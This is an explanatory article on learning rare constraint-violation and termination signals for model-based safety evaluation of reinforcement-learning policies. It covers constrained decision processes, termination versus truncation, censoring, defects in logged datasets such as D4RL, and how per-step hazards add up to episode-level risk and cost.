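# Learning rare constraint-violation and termination signals from logged data

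## What are cost and termination signals, and when must they be learned?

In reinforcement learning, a controller called a policy picks an action in each situation, and training favours actions that lead to more reward. A bad policy for a robot or a car breaks things, so engineers want to know, before they run a new policy, how often it will crash or fall. One approach is to simulate the policy in a model fitted to old recordings. Besides motion, the model has to predict a cost signal, which marks a forbidden event such as a collision, and a termination signal, which marks the end of an episode (one run of the task). Both signals are hard to learn, mostly because crashes and falls make up a tiny share of the recordings.

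### What a log contains

A log is a fixed set of recorded transitions, with no chance to collect more. Campa, Das and Das (2026), in *FaST*, work with logs of the usual form: each transition holds a state s, the action a, the next state s′, the reward r, and a flag d that equals 1 if the episode terminated there. Logs for safety work add a cost c, a number that is often just 0 or 1, with 1 for a step that violated a constraint. Termination means that something in the episode ended it, such as a fall or a reached goal. (A recording that stops because time ran out is a truncation, which is a different matter.)

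Cost and termination can coincide, as when a walking robot falls over, but either can occur without the other. A wheeled robot that drives across a forbidden patch of floor may incur a cost of 1 at every step there while the episode continues. A robot that reaches its goal ends the episode without incurring a cost.

The behaviour policy is the policy that produced the log, and for many logs nobody knows exactly what it was. The target policy is the new policy whose safety we want to assess. Because the two policies differ, the number of crashes in the log describes the behaviour policy and can't by itself show how safe the target policy is. A learned model is a way to estimate the target policy's safety from the log.

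### The constrained decision process

The standard formal setting is the constrained Markov decision process, which Huang, Ji and colleagues (2023), in *SafeDreamer*, take from a 1999 book by Eitan Altman. An ordinary Markov decision process has states, actions, a reward, and probabilities for the next state given the current state and action. The constrained version adds a cost function and a limit b. The aim is to find the policy π that maximises

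J_R(π) = E[ Σ γ^t r_t ]  subject to  J_C(π) = E[ Σ γ^t c_t ] ≤ b.

Here E is the average over the episodes the policy would produce, t is the step number, and γ is a discount factor, at most 1, that makes later steps count for less.

One reason to keep cost separate from reward, instead of subtracting a penalty, is that the two can conflict. *Constrained Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Robust Cross-Entropy Method* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a robot whose quickest path to the goal runs past flames. The reward draws the robot towards the flames while the cost signal pushes it away, so it may end up oscillating at the edge. With a single penalised score, someone must also decide how to weigh progress against damage.

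A limit on expected cost is a fairly weak guarantee, though. With b = 1 and no discounting, a policy that violates the constraint 100 times in one episode out of a hundred, and never in the others, is within the limit. *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline* (Xue, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses a hard constraint that the total cost must be zero.

Most of this literature uses J_C to train a policy. Checking a finished target policy π only requires estimating J_C(π) and comparing it with b, without the maximisation. *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey by Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), calls this use "model-mediated evaluation". They write that its value as evidence depends on whether the evaluating model is independent enough of the system under test, and whether the simulated conditions cover those the system will meet.

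### Cost and termination predictors on a dynamics model

A dynamics model is a learned function that predicts the next state from the current state and action. If it predicts images, or a compressed internal summary of them (a latent state), it is usually called a world model. Applying it over and over gives a simulated episode, or rollout. With a cost predictor and a termination predictor attached, each simulated step goes like this:

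1. The target policy chooses an action for the current simulated state.
2. The dynamics model produces the next state.
3. The cost predictor gives the probability of a violation at this step.
4. The termination predictor gives the probability that the episode ends here. If it ends, the rollout stops; otherwise the next step begins.

*FOSP* (Cao, Xin and colleagues, 2024) describes nearly this loop for robots that work from camera images, with both the reward and the cost predicted from the simulated state. The average total cost over many rollouts then estimates J_C(π). Huang and colleagues' formula for this estimate is the same as the earlier one for J_C, except that the next states come from the learned model instead of the real environment. Errors in either the learned dynamics or the cost predictor therefore directly affect the safety estimate.

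The predictors are usually small networks, or "heads", that share the world model's internal state. *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* describes Dreamer, a world model that predicts the reward and whether the episode continues. *SafeDreamer* and *FOSP* extend Dreamer with a cost head, which adds one term to the training loss, −ln p(c_t | s_t), the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the cost that occurred. *Scaling Offline Model-Based RL via Jointly-Optimized World-Action Model Pretraining* (2024) trains a termination head on logged data with the same kind of loss. If a head assigns a probability of 0.001 to a fall, the loss for that step is about 0.001 when the robot stays up and 6.9 when it falls. Rare events therefore affect training, but the loss from each is combined with the losses from a great many uneventful steps.

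The designs differ in what the head takes as input. Liu and colleagues treat cost as a function of the next state, which leaves little uncertainty about the cost once that state is known, since a robot lying on the floor has fallen. The uncertainty is in the dynamics model, and if that model never produces a fallen robot, even a perfect cost predictor will never register a fall. *SafeDojo* (2026) trains robot arms inside a video world model. Its safety head takes the latent state before a block of eight planned actions, together with the actions, and outputs eight contact probabilities without using the predicted frames. This avoids some of the errors in the predicted video, but the head must also predict where the actions will lead.

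Either kind of head can use only the information kept in the latent state. Wang and colleagues note that two histories can be equivalent for predicting reward but differ in a variable needed to choose between safe actions. If the compression discards that variable, no head can recover it.

The termination predictor also determines how long the rollout lasts. If it misses a fall, the simulated robot keeps walking and collects reward and cost in states that no real episode would contain. A false alarm cuts the rollout short and leaves out any violations that would have come later. The rollout can stop at random with the predicted probability, or whenever that probability passes a cutoff. *Regularizing a Model-based Policy Stationary Distribution to Stabilize Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) uses a cutoff of 0.5, after training the predictor with a loss that gives terminations extra weight.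 Campa and colleagues instead choose the cutoff that makes terminations as frequent in their synthetic data as in the log.

### When the rule can be written by hand

Sometimes the termination signal doesn't need to be learned, because a known rule can compute it from the state. Hopper, a standard test problem, is a simulated one-legged robot that has to hop forward. According to the documentation in Farama Foundation's *Hopper*, an episode terminates by default when the torso's height is no longer above 0.7 metres or its angle leaves the range from −0.2 to 0.2 radians (about 11 degrees either way). Height and angle are the first two numbers in the state, so anyone with a dynamics model for Hopper can apply the rule to each predicted state in a line or two of code. Rare positives are then no obstacle to the termination rule itself, but errors in the dynamics model can still make its result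 wrong. For example, if the real torso would have sunk to 0.68 metres and the model predicts 0.72, the rule will miss the fall.

Even Hopper's termination rule cannot be fully recovered from a log. An episode also ends if any other state variable leaves the range from −100 to 100, and the simulator checks velocities before clipping them to ±10 for the record. Velocities of 15 and 150 are therefore both logged as 10, although only 150 triggers termination. This matters little in Hopper, where episodes normally end with a fall, but it shows that an exact, documented rule can still depend on information missing from the log.

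There is some evidence that using an available rule works better than learning it from data. Park and Lee (2024), in *Model-based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Lower Expectile Q-Learning*, trained policies on rollouts for a set of maze tasks, first with the true termination rule and then with a three-layer network that had learned it from the data. Performance dropped sharply with the learned rule, and the score in one of the large mazes fell from 60.2 to 0.0. A better network might have lost less, and the scores measure how well the policies did the task, so they are only indirect evidence about safety estimates.

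In an intermediate case, the form of the rule is known but its numerical values are not. Campa and colleagues learn the termination rule for robots like Hopper with 50 randomised decision trees. Each split in a tree compares one variable with a threshold, which is the form of the true rule. They avoid the common practice of training each tree on a random resample of the data, because terminations are under 1% of the transitions in some of their datasets and a resample can leave them out entirely.

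### When it has to be learned

Some agents have no convenient state variables from which to compute a cost. Liu and colleagues consider a robot that must reach a goal while avoiding hazardous areas. It perceives its surroundings by lidar, which measures distances with laser light, and the only safety information it receives is a signal when it has violated a constraint. No one can readily write down which patterns of lidar readings amount to a violation. Their other example is a car with a camera. Records of past accidents are easy to get, but a formula for which images are unsafe would have to cover hitting a tree, leaving the road, and countless other accidents. In such cases, the cost function has to be learned from labelled examples.

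The labels can come from several sources, and the source affects what the predicted probability means. In the simplest case, a simulator or sensor reports each contact. *SafeDojo* trains its world model and safety head on 1,500 simulated trajectories for each group of tasks, half of them with collisions. That is far more data than a real robot would provide, and for the real robot the system uses 50 collision-free demonstrations per task and no unsafe data.

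Qu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *VLM-SAFE*, argue that even a collision signal misses much of what makes driving dangerous. A car approaching a stopped school bus while children cross is in a hazardous situation well before it hits anyone. They give a vision-language model (which takes both images and text) the camera image and the car's speed, and it returns a safety score between 0 and 1, which their world model learns to predict. Predicting this score may well help train a careful policy. But the score is one model's rating of a scene, and even a perfect predictor of it may be wrong about how often cars in such scenes crash.

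The labels can also be much coarser. *OSIL* (2026) learns from whole trajectories marked as non-preferred, and its cost model estimates how likely a state and action are to be non-preferred. This estimate helps indicate which behaviour is worse, but it is not directly a violation rate.

Xue and colleagues use the fewest violations, with logs that contain none or at most 100 unsafe transitions kept separately. They give a language model a written description of the constraint and have it write the cost function as a program. If the program misses any known unsafe transition, or if the share of safe data it flags falls outside a chosen range, the language model tries again. This is in effect a return to the hand-written rule, and it needs state variables that someone can explain in words. They also instruct the model to write a rule stricter than the real constraint, so that states close to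 a violation count as violations too. This is sensible for training a cautious policy, but the rule will tend to overestimate how often the policy will break the actual constraint.

### A walking robot that falls once in a thousand steps

The rest of the argument uses the example of a walking robot with a log of 10,000 episodes, each capped at 100 steps. At each step, the robot falls with probability 0.001, and a fall ends the episode. The probability of failing at a given step, given no failure so far, is called the hazard. A real robot's hazard rises sharply when it trips, but a constant hazard keeps the arithmetic easy.

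The chance of surviving all 100 steps is 0.999^100, or about 0.905, so about 952 of the 10,000 episodes end in a fall. Because falls cut episodes short, the average length is 95.2 steps and the log holds about 952,000 steps. The base rate, meaning the share of cases that contain a failure, is 0.1% per step and 9.5% per episode. If a fall costs 1 and there is no discounting, J_C is 0.095 for the behaviour policy.

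Three difficulties follow. The first is that the log contains few positive examples. Setting aside a fifth of the episodes for testing leaves about 760 falls to learn from, spread over every way the robot can fall. A better behaviour policy would produce even fewer examples of failure. If the robot fell a tenth as often, a log of 10,000 episodes would contain only about 100 falls.

Another problem is that models miss failures, and common measures of quality do not reveal it. A classifier that always predicts "safe" is correct on 99.9% of the steps in this log. Liu and colleagues warned of this problem in 2020, and chose their classifier and mix of training data with it in mind. Even a good predictor can miss every failure. If the termination predictor has learned the hazard exactly and outputs 0.001 at every step, then with a cutoff of 0.5 no rollout will ever end in a fall, and the estimated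 J_C will be 0 when the true value is 0.095.

Finally, a predictor can have high accuracy and still give wrong probabilities. With that cutoff, a predictor that gives 0.0001 at every step and one that gives 0.01 are both 99.9% accurate, but over the logged steps the first implies about 95 falls and the second about 9,520. Ranking risky steps above safe ones, known as discrimination, is not enough either, because dividing every probability by ten leaves the ranking unchanged. A safety estimate needs calibration, meaning that events given a probability of 0.1% happen about 0.1% of the time. Giving the rare falls extra weight in training helps a model catch them, but it also raises the predicted probabilities, which can easily spoil the calibration.

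## What does an end-of-episode flag in a log mean?

The figures for the walking robot depend on knowing which episodes ended in a fall. Many logs leave this unclear because they have a single end-of-episode flag, which can mean a fall, a reached goal, a time limit, a person pressing the stop button, or a broken sensor. A predictor trained on the flag learns to predict whatever the flag marks, which may have little to do with safety.

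| What ended the episode | What it shows about falls | What a fall predictor learns from a misreading |
|---|---|---|
| A fall | The robot fell at this step | Read as a time limit: falls never happen |
| A reached goal | No fall so far, and none possible later | Read as a fall: states near the goal are dangerous |
| A time limit | No fall so far | Read as a fall: ordinary walking is far more dangerous than it is |
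| A human stop | No fall so far, but one may have been close | Read as a fall: whatever worries the supervisor. Read as a time limit: those same states are safe |
| A sensor fault | Nothing after the last good reading | Read as a fall: whatever tends to precede faults, such as a dusty lens, causes falls |

### Termination and truncation

Reinforcement learning libraries already separate some of these endings. *Gymnasium* (Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2024) describes a widely used library of simulated tasks that flags terminations and truncations separately. It illustrates the difference with a race over a fixed number of laps. If the finish is a termination, a car is not penalised for crossing the line when it is about to crash. Treating the finish as a truncation instead makes training favour driving as though the race went on, which is slower but safer.

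The distinction matters because many algorithms estimate V(s), the reward still to come from a state s, and train the estimate towards the target

y = r + γ (1 − d) V(s′).

Setting d = 1 removes future reward from the calculation. This is correct when the robot falls but wrong when it reaches a time limit, because it could have kept walking. OpenAI Gym, the predecessor of Gymnasium, returned one "done" flag for both cases and put the cause in a side field that many programmers overlooked. Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium Terminated Truncated Step API* reports that only one of the top four Google results for "DQN tutorial" (DQN is a standard algorithm) in July 2022 handled the difference correctly. The library has returned separate flags since version 0.26. *Learning to Locomote* (2020) reports significant improvements from treating time limits as non-terminal, particularly for two simulated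 robots that often reach the limit.

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns about the opposite mistake, leaving out the factor (1 − d), which makes the agent learn to expect reward after the episode is over. It also warns about flags and rewards that are off by one step, an error that often makes learning worse without crashing the program. For a fall predictor, a flag one row late would label the first upright step of the next episode as the fall.

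The two flags are meant for value estimation, though, and neither reliably indicates that something went wrong. Farama Foundation's *Handling Time Limits* gives a robot going out of bounds as an example of truncation, but leaving the bounds may be exactly the violation that someone wants to predict. Conversely, an episode can terminate when nothing has gone wrong. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (2017) separates time limits that belong to the task, like the length of a match, from those that only make training more convenient. Gymnasium's documentation follows this distinction and treats reaching a limit that belongs to the task as a termination.

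In some data, termination means success. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) generated 110 trajectories for each of 15 robot-arm tasks. Successful trajectories have a termination signal, while unsuccessful ones time out after 500 steps, so reading "terminated" as "failed" would reverse the labels.

### Truncation as censoring

Survival analysis, the branch of statistics that studies the time until an event such as a patient's death, has long-standing methods for unfinished records. If a patient is still alive when the study ends, the record is censored, meaning it shows that the patient survived up to that date but not when death will come. Similarly, a truncated episode shows that no fall happened before the cutoff, but not whether or when one would have happened later.

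Write h_t for the hazard at step t, which may depend on the state and action there. If the robot falls at step T, the probability of the episode's outcome is

L = (1 − h_1)(1 − h_2) … (1 − h_{T−1}) · h_T,

that is, it survived every step before T and then fell. If the recording stops after step T with the robot still upright, the last factor changes:

L = (1 − h_1)(1 − h_2) … (1 − h_{T−1}) · (1 − h_T).

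Taking logarithms turns the products into sums, where each survived step contributes ln(1 − h_t) and each fall contributes ln h_T. The negative of this sum is the loss that the termination heads already use, with a label of 0 on every survived step and 1 on every fall. An ordinary step-by-step classifier therefore handles truncation correctly, as long as the last row of a truncated episode is labeled 0.

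In the walking-robot example, counting time-limit endings as falls makes the estimated hazard more than ten times too high. When the hazard is constant, the likelihood is highest at h = F/N, the number of falls divided by the number of steps. With 952 falls in about 952,000 steps, this gives the true value of 0.001. Including the roughly 9,050 time-limit endings raises the count to about 10,000 and the estimate to 0.0105. In rollouts of 100 steps, about 65% of the simulated robots would then fall, when the correct figure is 9.5%. A predictor that also receives the step number would do even worse. It could learn that step 100 always brings a fall, and every rollout would then end in one.

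Discarding the unfinished episodes as incomplete is no better. The 952 episodes that ended in a fall contain only about 47,300 steps, so the estimate becomes 0.020, twenty times the true hazard. The discarded episodes held about 905,000 steps of walking without a fall, which is most of the evidence that walking is fairly safe.

The formula for a censored episode is valid only if, given the states and actions in the log, the reason for stopping is unrelated to whether the robot was about to fall. A time limit fixed in advance meets this condition, but a human stop usually doesn't. If a supervisor catches half of the falling robots one step before they go down, and the log marks these stops as truncations, it records only half the falls, about 476, over nearly the same number of steps. The estimated hazard is then 0.0005, half the true one. Counting every stop as a fall can overestimate the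 hazard, because supervisors also stop robots that would have recovered. With 476 falls and 1,500 stops in 900,000 steps, the estimated hazard is about 0.0005 if the stops are treated as truncations and 0.0022 if they are treated as falls. The log alone can't narrow this range, since nobody saw what would have happened without the stops.

Sensor faults need the same care. A camera that fails at random only censors the episode, but if a fall breaks the camera, the recording may end just before it shows the fall.

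An episode can also end because the robot reached its goal. When estimating the hazard of a fall, we can treat reaching the goal as censoring, because it ends the period in which the robot is at risk. But a rollout then needs a separate rule or predictor for reaching the goal. Without one, the simulated robot walks past the goal and may fall after a real episode would have ended.

### Defects in real datasets

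A log can have correct flags and still mislead a model about what a failure looks like. D4RL is a widely used collection of logs for training policies offline. The documentation of D4RL describes separate fields for "terminals", for endings such as falling over, and "timeouts", for episodes that reach the maximum length. However, Campa and colleagues point out that the terminal rows for its walking robots pair the last state before the end with a next state from the simulator after its reset. The robot is toppling in one state and back in its starting pose in the next. (They leave these rows out when they train their dynamics model.)

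*Deep Dive* (Towers, 2025) describes one way such rows can arise. When many copies of a simulator run in parallel, each finished copy has to restart. In one mode, the step that ends an episode returns the first observation of the new episode and puts the true final observation in a separate field. Code that saves only the ordinary output therefore loses the observation that shows the fall.

Predictors that look at the next state are especially affected when the log stores the reset state in its place. A hand-written rule applied to the reset state will report no fall, because the robot is upright. A learned classifier could score almost perfectly on logged data by detecting the sudden jump to the starting pose. But that jump is an artefact of the recording, and a dynamics model trained on ordinary steps will rarely produce it, so the classifier may hardly ever signal a fall in a rollout.

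Software that loads the data can change it further. By default, PyTorch's *Source code for torchrl.data.datasets.d4rl* fills in the unknown next observation with zeros at the end of every episode, including those that ended with a time-out. In Hopper, the simulated one-legged robot, a row of zeros has a torso height of 0, below the limit of 0.7 metres, so the hand-written rule for falls would count every time-out as a fall. According to a warning in the same code, the D4RL library's formatting can be inconsistent, and the time-out flags can be missing from some versions of the data. TensorFlow distributes a copy of D4RL's data for HalfCheetah, a two-legged running robot, and has revised it once to add a flag for the last step and again to take account of the next observation. Two teams that both say they used "D4RL" may therefore have trained their termination predictors on different labels.

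Some datasets don't set the terminal flag at all. *Benchmarking Offline Reinforcement Learning on Real-Robot Hardware* (Gürtler, Blaes and colleagues, 2023) presents data from a three-armed robot that pushes or lifts a cube. Every pushing episode lasts 15 seconds and every lifting episode 30, and by default the flag is never set. This is because the observations don't include the time left, so a cube far from its goal looks the same at the start of an episode, when there is plenty of time to move it, as at the end. Marking the ends as terminal would teach the agent to expect different amounts of reward from the same observation.

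A termination predictor trained on this data learns never to predict termination. Setting the flag at every episode end is an option, but it could be more misleading. At 50 steps per second, a pushing episode has about 750 steps, so the flag would appear on roughly 0.13% of rows. That is close to the walking robot's rate of 0.1% and looks believable for rare failures, but every flag would mark a time limit.

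The lifting robot sometimes drops the cube, which might matter for a safety estimate. Gürtler and colleagues counted how often this happens by searching the log for episodes in which the cube came within 2 centimetres of the goal height and later lay flat on the ground. Someone who wants a cost signal for this data can therefore compute one from the cube's position and ignore the terminal flag.

### Logs that stop at the first violation

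In many logs, an episode ends as soon as something bad happens, either to protect the equipment or because the task is over. In one of Li and colleagues' examples, an agent moves around a grid that contains lava, and every trajectory that touches the lava stops early. The log therefore doesn't show what would have happened next. If a constraint violation ends the recording, no logged episode can contain more than one violation, and the total cost in the log is just the number of episodes with a violation.

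Suppose a wheeled robot enters a forbidden patch of floor in one episode out of ten and needs 20 steps to cross it. With a cost of 1 per step in the patch and no discounting, its expected cost J_C is 2. If the log ends each episode at the first violation, the estimate is only 0.1. With a limit b of 1, the robot appears to be well within the limit when its actual expected cost is twice the limit. A learned model can't easily correct this, because the log has no examples of driving inside the patch. The estimate is fine if the target policy will also be stopped at its first violation, but too low if the robot will keep going.

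Early stopping also affects how much of each behaviour the log contains. Li and colleagues plotted score against episode length for D4RL's robots and found that in one Hopper dataset the score is almost proportional to the length, because bad episodes end early. Bad behaviour therefore makes up a smaller share of the rows than of the episodes.

Filtering can remove the remaining failures. In another experiment, Li and colleagues deleted every transition with a non-zero cost before training policies on a safety benchmark. The results were comparable to the best specialised methods, and costs were generally low except on one group of tasks. Filtering was a reasonable way to train a cautious policy because their algorithms avoid situations that the data doesn't cover. But a cost predictor would have only zeros to learn from in the filtered data, so anyone estimating a policy's safety needs the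 original log.

### When an observer decides to stop

Human stops are the hardest endings to interpret, partly because people often react to a series of mistakes and not just to the latest one. Tennenholtz, Merlis and colleagues (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Terminator*, model this directly. An observer, such as a passenger in a self-driving car, assigns a cost to each state and action. The agent never sees these costs, only whether the observer has ended the episode. At step h, this happens with probability

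ρ_h = σ( c_1(s_1, a_1) + … + c_h(s_h, a_h) − b ),  where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

The function σ turns any number into a probability, and b (here not the cost limit) sets the chance of a stop when no cost has built up. With b = 6.9, that chance is 0.1% per step. If each careless manoeuvre adds a cost of 1, the chance rises to 2% after three manoeuvres and 52% after seven. Costs can also be negative, so good driving can offset earlier mistakes.

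In this model, the hazard depends on the history as well as the current state. The same car in the same lane may have a 0.1% or a 52% chance of a stop, and a termination head whose only input is the current scene can't distinguish the two cases. Tennenholtz and colleagues show that the current state and the accumulated cost are enough for the agent to act optimally. A simulator built on this model would have to track the accumulated cost through each rollout.

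They learn the hidden costs with the same likelihood as before, with ρ_h as the hazard and a penalty on large costs. Steps without a stop carry information because the observer could have stopped at each one and didn't. Suppose a way of driving has either a 2% or a 5% chance of a stop per step. A run of 100 steps without a stop has a probability of 13% at the lower figure and 0.6% at the higher, so it is strong evidence for the lower one. The evidence is much weaker when stops are rare. If the chance per step is either 0.1% or 0.2%, the same run has a probability of 90% or 82%, so it barely favors the lower figure.

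The same difficulty appears in their theoretical results. Their first theorem bounds the error in the estimated cost of a state and action at a given step. With high probability, this error shrinks at least as fast as 1/√n, where n is the number of visits, up to constants and a logarithmic factor. One of the constants is √κ, where κ is the largest possible value of 1/(ρ(1 − ρ)). This value is 4 when the chance of a stop is 50% and about 1,000 when it is 0.1%, so getting the same guarantee takes about 250 times as many visits in the rare case. The second theorem covers an agent that keeps collecting data. The total reward it loses compared with the best policy grows no faster than the square root of the number of episodes, again up to a logarithmic factor, so the average loss per episode tends to zero. Both results assume a finite set of states and actions, and that observers follow the formula.

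For larger problems, Tennenholtz and colleagues trained neural networks to estimate the costs and tested them in a five-lane driving game. In the first test, a simulated passenger disliked the car collecting coins. Their method earned an average reward of 8.7, against 5.9 for the best standard alternative, which subtracts a fixed penalty at each stop. In the second, the passenger was simulated by a model trained on 512 examples, collected from five people who watched recorded drives and stopped them in situations of "continual discomfort". Their method scored 8.3 against 7.4, a gap smaller than the variation between training runs, although a version with an added cost penalty reached 11.8. The method also did better on four simplified Atari games, with a large gain in Breakout (8.2 against 1.4) and almost none in Asterix.

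These experiments measured reward, so they give only indirect evidence that the stop probabilities were right. The method also uses the lowest of three estimates for each cost, which encourages an agent to explore but would tend to understate the chance of a stop in a safety estimate. The formula is still useful for logs with human stops because it provides a principled way to attribute a stop to earlier steps. But its output is the probability that a person will intervene, and converting that to the probability of a crash requires other data.

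### What a log should record

Most of these problems are easy to prevent during recording but hard to fix later. TensorFlow's format for D4RL has separate fields for the first step, the last step and a terminal state, so a last step that isn't terminal must be a truncation. However, falls and reached goals still share the same flag. A log for safety work should therefore also record whether each episode ended because of a failure, a reached goal, a time limit, a human stop or a fault. For human stops, it should include the instructions the supervisors followed, since people told to prevent crashes will stop a car at different moments from people told to avoid discomfort.

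The log should keep the final observation from before any reset and a cost for every step, including the last. If the robot can safely continue after a violation, it should do so in at least some episodes, because only those episodes show directly how much cost follows the first violation. If it can't, the documentation should state that recording stops at the first violation, so that nobody mistakes a count of first violations for a total cost.

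## How do per-step predictions add up to the risk and cost of an episode?

A termination predictor gives one hazard for each simulated step, but someone deciding whether to run a new policy needs to know the chance that the robot falls during a whole episode and the episode's total cost. Computing these involves multiplying many per-step survival probabilities, each close to 1, so an error too small to notice at any single step can become large by the end of the episode.

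### From hazards to the risk of an episode

Write S_t for the probability that the robot is still upright after t steps:

S_t = (1 − h_1)(1 − h_2) … (1 − h_t), with S_0 = 1.

The probability of a fall at exactly step t is S_{t−1} h_t, which equals S_{t−1} − S_t. In the sum over steps 1 to H, the intermediate terms cancel, and the probability of a fall within H steps is

1 − S_H = 1 − ∏ (1 − h_t).

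The formula only requires each h_t to be the probability of a fall at step t given what has happened so far in that episode. The steps don't have to be independent, so a stumble at step 40 may raise the hazard at step 41.

When hazards are small, the survival probability S_H is close to exp(−sum of the hazards), so halving every hazard changes S_H to about its square root. The walking robot, with a true hazard of 0.001 per step, has a 9.5% risk of falling within 100 steps and a 63% risk within 1,000. A predictor that estimates half the true hazard puts these risks at 4.9% and 39%. The gap between the true and estimated risks is widest at about 1,400 steps, where they are 75% and 50%. In much longer episodes, both approach 100%.

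Hazards depend on the state and so differ between rollouts. The per-step survival probabilities should therefore be multiplied within each rollout before the results are averaged across rollouts. Suppose half of the rollouts have a hazard of 0.002 at every step and the other half have none. Over 1,000 steps, 86% of the first half end in a fall, so the overall risk is 43%. Averaging the hazards first gives a hazard of 0.001 and a risk of 63%, which is far too high.

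Discounting also understates an episode's risk, because it weights later steps as if every step carried an extra chance of ending the episode. Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023), in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, use a discount factor of 0.997 for the third version of Dreamer. This is equivalent to an extra hazard of 0.3% per step, three times the walking robot's. Over 1,000 steps, the robot falls an average of 0.63 times per episode, but the discounted figure is 0.25.

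*Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models* (Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues, 2020) introduced the second version of Dreamer, which combines discounting and termination in one head. The head's training target is 0.999 during an episode and 0 at the end, so it should learn to output 0.999 for a safe step. Anyone who reads the remaining 0.001 as a hazard will wrongly conclude that a robot that never falls has a 9.5% risk of falling within 100 steps.

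### How termination errors change the cost estimate

Cost accumulates only while the episode is running, so each step's cost has to be multiplied by the probability of getting that far. Let c_t be the expected ordinary cost at step t, meaning cost from anything except a fall, and let C be the cost of a fall. Without discounting,

J_C = Σ S_{t−1} (c_t + h_t C).

Suppose the walking robot steps outside a marked lane on 2% of its steps, at a cost of 1 each time. If it never fell, a 100-step episode would cost 2.00 on average. With the true hazard of 0.001 per step, the average episode lasts 95.2 steps and the ordinary cost is 1.90. A predicted hazard of 0.01 shortens the average rollout to 63.4 steps and lowers the ordinary cost to 1.27, a third below the true value, because the simulated robot falls sooner and takes fewer steps outside the lane.

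| Predicted hazard | Risk of a fall in 100 steps | Ordinary cost | Total if a fall costs 1 | Total if a fall costs 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 0.0005 | 4.9% | 1.95 | 2.00 | 2.44 |
| 0.001 (true) | 9.5% | 1.90 | 2.00 | 2.86 |
| 0.01 | 63% | 1.27 | 1.90 | 7.61 |

If a fall costs 1, a predictor that misses every fall still gets the total cost right to two decimal places. It leaves out the cost of the fall but adds the ordinary cost of the steps that would have followed. A fall comes about halfway through the episode on average, so there are about 50 of these steps at 0.02 each, or about 1 altogether. The two errors cancel only by coincidence, and they would not cancel if a fall cost 10.

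Errors in the cost predictor can also hide termination errors. A model that predicts a hazard of 0.01 and an ordinary cost of 0.03 per step also gives an ordinary cost of 1.90 per episode, although both predictions are wrong. Matching the average cost in the log is therefore weak evidence that a model is accurate, so it makes sense to compare the number of falls, the average episode length and the cost per step separately.

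A missed fall can also add much more than 0.02 per step. If the dynamics model shows the robot lying on the floor and the cost predictor outputs 1 for every step it stays there, missing every fall adds about 4.8 to the average cost. With a fall cost of 1, the estimate rises from 2.0 to 6.8. If the log stops at each fall, the cost predictor's output for a robot on the floor is largely a guess.

To tell which way the estimate for an episode is off, we need to know how many false alarms a model raises as well as how many endings it catches. *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next* (2026) reports the share of endings caught for agents that issue text commands in the simulated environment ScienceWorld. A world model that kept learning alongside the agent predicted 73–75% of the steps that ended an episode, while a fixed model predicted about half. The paper gives no matching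 count of false alarms, so the simulated episodes could still be too long or too short on average.

### Three ways to end a simulated episode

A rollout can stop at the first step where the predicted probability passes a threshold. *Transformers are Sample-Efficient World Models* (2022) describes a model of Atari games that stops the imagined game as soon as it predicts an ending.

Stopping at a threshold works well if the predictor is nearly certain at the moment of failure. Li, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Normalizing Flows are Capable World Models*, give an example from Flappy Bird, a game in which a bird flies through gaps between pipes. Two action sequences led to collisions at steps 8 and 4, and the predicted probability of death first passed 0.5 at steps 8 and 3, respectively. A threshold of 0.5 would therefore have ended both rollouts at about the right time. But if the risk is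 small at each of many steps, as with the walking robot, the prediction never reaches 0.5 and the estimated risk is zero.

The second option is to end the rollout at random at each step, with the predicted probability, as *Simulus* (2025) does. If the hazards are right, 9.5% of the walking robot's 100-step rollouts will end in a fall on average. The count varies by chance, so a thousand rollouts give 95 falls, give or take 9. For a robot that falls a tenth as often, they give 10, give or take 3, which is a relative error of about 30%.

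The third option is to let the rollout continue and multiply each step's cost by the survival weight S_{t−1}. This averages over all possible endings instead of sampling one, which removes the noise from sampling the ending. With a constant hazard, a single rollout gives exactly 9.5%. The weighting reduces noise less when the termination predictor takes the next state as input. The dynamics model has already produced an upright or a fallen robot by then, so the hazard is close to 0 or 1 and the weight behaves much like a sampled ending.

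The three options also respond differently to a biased predictor. Suppose the true hazard is 0 and the predictor gives 0.01 at every step. A threshold of 0.5 ignores this error, while a sampled ending or a survival weight turns it into a 63% predicted risk over 100 steps. But the threshold would also miss a real hazard of 0.01, because it ignores every probability below 0.5. Sampling or weighting is therefore better for estimating the risk of a rare failure, but the probabilities have to be well calibrated.

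### Survival weights in Puppeteer and later models

The idea of a partial ending is older than today's world models. *Learning to Predict Independent of Span* (2015) calls it "soft termination" and gives the example of a robot that might break in reality but never does in the simulation it learns from. In 2020, Hafner and colleagues weighted the training losses of DreamerV2's policy by cumulative predicted discounts.

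*Hierarchical World Models as Visual Whole-Body Humanoid Controllers* (2024) applied the idea to planning, in which an agent tries out many sequences of actions in its model and carries out the start of the best one. The system, Puppeteer, controls a simulated humanoid that runs, climbs stairs and jumps over gaps. An episode ends after 500 steps, or earlier if any part of the body other than a foot touches the floor. Puppeteer builds on an existing planner, TD-MPC2, and adds a termination head that takes the latent state and the action and outputs the probability that the episode ends. The head trains together with the rest of the model, using the usual cross-entropy loss. (Hansen, Su and Wang, in *TD-MPC2*, announced support for tasks with such endings in their own code in April 2025.)

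Training can use recorded endings to decide where to cut off future reward, but planning has to rely on predicted endings, which can be noisy. Suppose the predicted probability of termination for a stumbling robot is 0.45 under one plan and 0.55 under a nearly identical one. With a threshold of 0.5, the first plan would keep all of its later reward and the second would lose all of it. Puppeteer instead carries a cumulative weight through the rollout, so the first plan would keep 55% of its later reward and the second 45%. This is a good reason for the design, but there is little direct evidence of how much it helps, because the main ablations vary the training data, the planning and the pretraining. The weight also smooths out only errors that go both ways, so it will be too high if the predicted probabilities are always too low.

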